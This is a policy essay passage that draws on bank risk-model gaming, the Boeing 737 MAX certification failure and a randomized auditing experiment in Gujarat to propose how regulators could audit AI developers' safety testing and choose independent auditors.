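Behn and colleagues used the central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, only 45 had adopted the new approach, most of them very large. Supervisors could not examine all the models at once, so these banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages. During the transition, the banks estimated default risk for all their loans, but the estimates affected capital requirements only for the loans they had already moved. The researchers could therefore compare estimates that saved a bank money with estimates that did not.

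The banks were much too optimistic about loans under approved models, where a lower estimate reduced their costs. They predicted on average that 1.8% of these loans would default within a year, and 2.6% did. For loans still under the old rules, where nothing depended on the estimate, the same banks were slightly too cautious, predicting 2.6% when 2.2% defaulted.

To rule out the possibility that the two sets of loans went to different kinds of borrower, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from more than one of these banks in the same year, with one loan under each set of rules. The banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default should have been similar, but the estimates under approved models were 22 to 29% lower.

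The banks also charged higher interest on loans under approved models, on average 8.8% compared with 7.9%. This suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they had told the supervisor. However, the interest figures cover only a small part of the sample, and the researchers inferred them from other data.

The table divides the loans under approved models into four equal groups, according to the banks' own estimates.

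| Group of loans | Actual defaults compared with predicted | Capital required per €100 of unsecured lending | Capital required at actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimated risk | About 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second lowest | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Second highest | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest estimated risk | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Honest mistakes would explain some of this pattern. When researchers sort loans by estimated risk, those whose risk the banks happened to underestimate end up in the lowest-risk group. But honest mistakes should also have led to overestimates in the highest-risk group, and even there more borrowers defaulted than the banks had predicted. Using actual default rates, Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

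They do not accuse the banks of fraud. They also consider a more innocent explanation, that the bank most optimistic about a borrower tends to win its business. Even then, the banks would have had too little capital.

### Why approving a model was not enough

The German supervisors were public officials rather than auditors hired by the banks, but their independence did not stop them from approving models that later underestimated risk. They had hundreds of models to check and looked at them one at a time, which made a consistent bias hard to detect. They also did not see the interest rates on the loans.

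Timing made their job harder. The underestimates were worse for loans that banks made after the new rules took effect than for loans from the year before. A supervisor could have had good reason to approve a model that worked well on past loans, but the bank's behaviour changed once its capital depended on the results. An official who approves an AI company's test methods could have the same problem, because a test that worked during research may become less reliable once a high score can delay a release. The official would need to check the method again after the company starts relying on it.

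The study also suggests a way to detect this kind of bias. The AI Office could ask several developers to run their own biology tests on the same model with public weights that none of them made. None would have much to gain from a low score. If a developer worked harder to draw out that model's abilities than it did with its own models, its reports on those would deserve a closer look. Officials could also compare what a company tells them about a model with what it tells customers and investors, much as the researchers compared default estimates with interest rates.

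Behn and colleagues doubt that hiring more supervisors would have solved the problem and favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. Later reforms partly follow this approach by setting minimum values for banks' estimates and limiting how far a bank's own models can reduce the capital it must hold. An AI regulator could likewise require basic protection against theft for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whatever the company's own tests show. Some harmless models would have more protection than they need, but a company could not avoid the requirement by running a weak test.

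The main difference from AI is the number of failures. The researchers had about 6,000 defaults under approved models to compare with the predictions, while there are few or no past cases of the catastrophes that safety frameworks aim to prevent. Suppose a company claims that its models have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, when the real chance is one in 100. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% likely if the company is right and still 90% likely if it is wrong:

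0.999^10 = 99%

0.99^10 = 90%

A decade of safe operation would therefore hardly help regulators decide whether to believe the company. They could instead ask for predictions about more frequent events. Before a release, for example, a developer could predict how many harmful requests will get past its filters in the first three months. An outside team would then search a random sample of conversations to check the prediction. A bad record on such predictions would be a strong reason to doubt that the company can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, though a good record would not prove that it can.

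### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's inquiry, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that a single failed sensor could wrongly trigger the software. It also found that Boeing had planned to downplay MCAS and that pilots were not told about it.

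The FAA delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid them. The Boeing vice president in charge of safety and compliance also ran this programme. These employees knew the aircraft well and could work quickly, but they had to report problems that could delay Boeing's work and cost it money. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the committee identified production pressure and a culture of concealment as among the main factors.

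Delegation can also weaken a regulator's expertise. Engineers who mostly read other people's assessments get less practice at finding faults in a design, and may eventually be unable to tell when an assessment has left something out. The AI Office could face this problem if it relied on outside contractors for all its model tests. It could maintain its skills by having its own staff run some tests from start to finish.

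Weak oversight can have causes other than a lack of skill. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. Training more engineers would do little good if managers overruled them in the company's favour. The practice reports with hidden faults described earlier could help tell these problems apart. If officials miss the faults, they need more expertise. If they find them but approve similar reports from real companies, the problem is more likely to be pressure or loyalty.

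Boeing and the FAA suggested that the approval had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the regulations were flawed. In the terms used for AI, the aircraft could have passed an adherence review and still failed an adequacy review.

The Boeing case also weakens the argument that companies will avoid disasters out of self-interest. Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the company lost billions of dollars. Boeing had a strong financial reason to prevent the crashes, but the pressure to deliver aircraft was immediate and the danger seemed remote.

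An inquiry into one failure can't show how often delegation goes wrong. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so its judgements of blame come from one party. But the staff had far more evidence than any outside reviewer of an AI company has had. Over 18 months, the committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records, conducted two dozen official interviews, and heard from whistleblowers who approached it directly. By comparison, the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI's offices.

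The committee also had two crashes whose causes it could trace. The MAX had carried passengers for 17 months before the first one, so a reviewer who judged it by its accident record during that time would have found nothing wrong. Even after the first crash, the aircraft stayed in service until the second, less than five months later. With AI, a reviewer may have to warn of a danger before any accident, on evidence that the company can more easily dispute.

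### Who should choose and pay AI auditors

Only the Gujarat experiment tested what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. When Duflo and colleagues published it, the company being audited hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of. Their results are good evidence for changing this, but because Duflo and colleagues tested four changes together, they can't tell how much each contributed.

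They argue that the changes depended on one another. Auditors could have taken the higher fees and gone on inventing readings if nobody had repeated their checks. If companies had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have brought in clients even with repeat checks. Some separate evidence supports the bonus, since auditors under the new system began reporting noticeably higher pollution just when the bonus began. If a government set up a pooled fund for AI auditors but let companies keep choosing them, it would be relying on an arrangement that nobody tested in Gujarat. State laws that require annual AI audits could end up closer to Gujarat's old system if companies choose and pay the auditors.

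Choosing AI auditors at random would be harder than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, far more than the number of organisations that can test a frontier model well. An AI auditor also needs time to learn a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for industries where this is the case. An independent board could draw an auditor from a short list of qualified candidates and appoint it for three years, with no immediate renewal. The company could object to a candidate on security grounds, but the board would decide whether the objection was justified.

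The new system might also become less effective over time. The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat checks could eventually collude with the auditors. This may be a greater risk in AI, where many reviewers already know one another. The board could reduce this risk by having a government institute do the repeat checks, preferably one in another country.

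Regulators could test whether the results from Indian factories apply to AI companies by running a similar experiment. Suppose developers publish 48 model reports a year, as in the earlier staffing example. A regulator could randomly assign 24 of them to auditors chosen and paid by an independent board, and let the companies hire auditors for the rest. A second team would then check the main finding of every audit. If errors were as common as false reports were in Gujarat, the second team would find about seven bad audits among the 24 the companies arranged and about one among the other 24. If the hiring method made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 20. One year would therefore be just enough for a first answer, and a second year would make it much more reliable.
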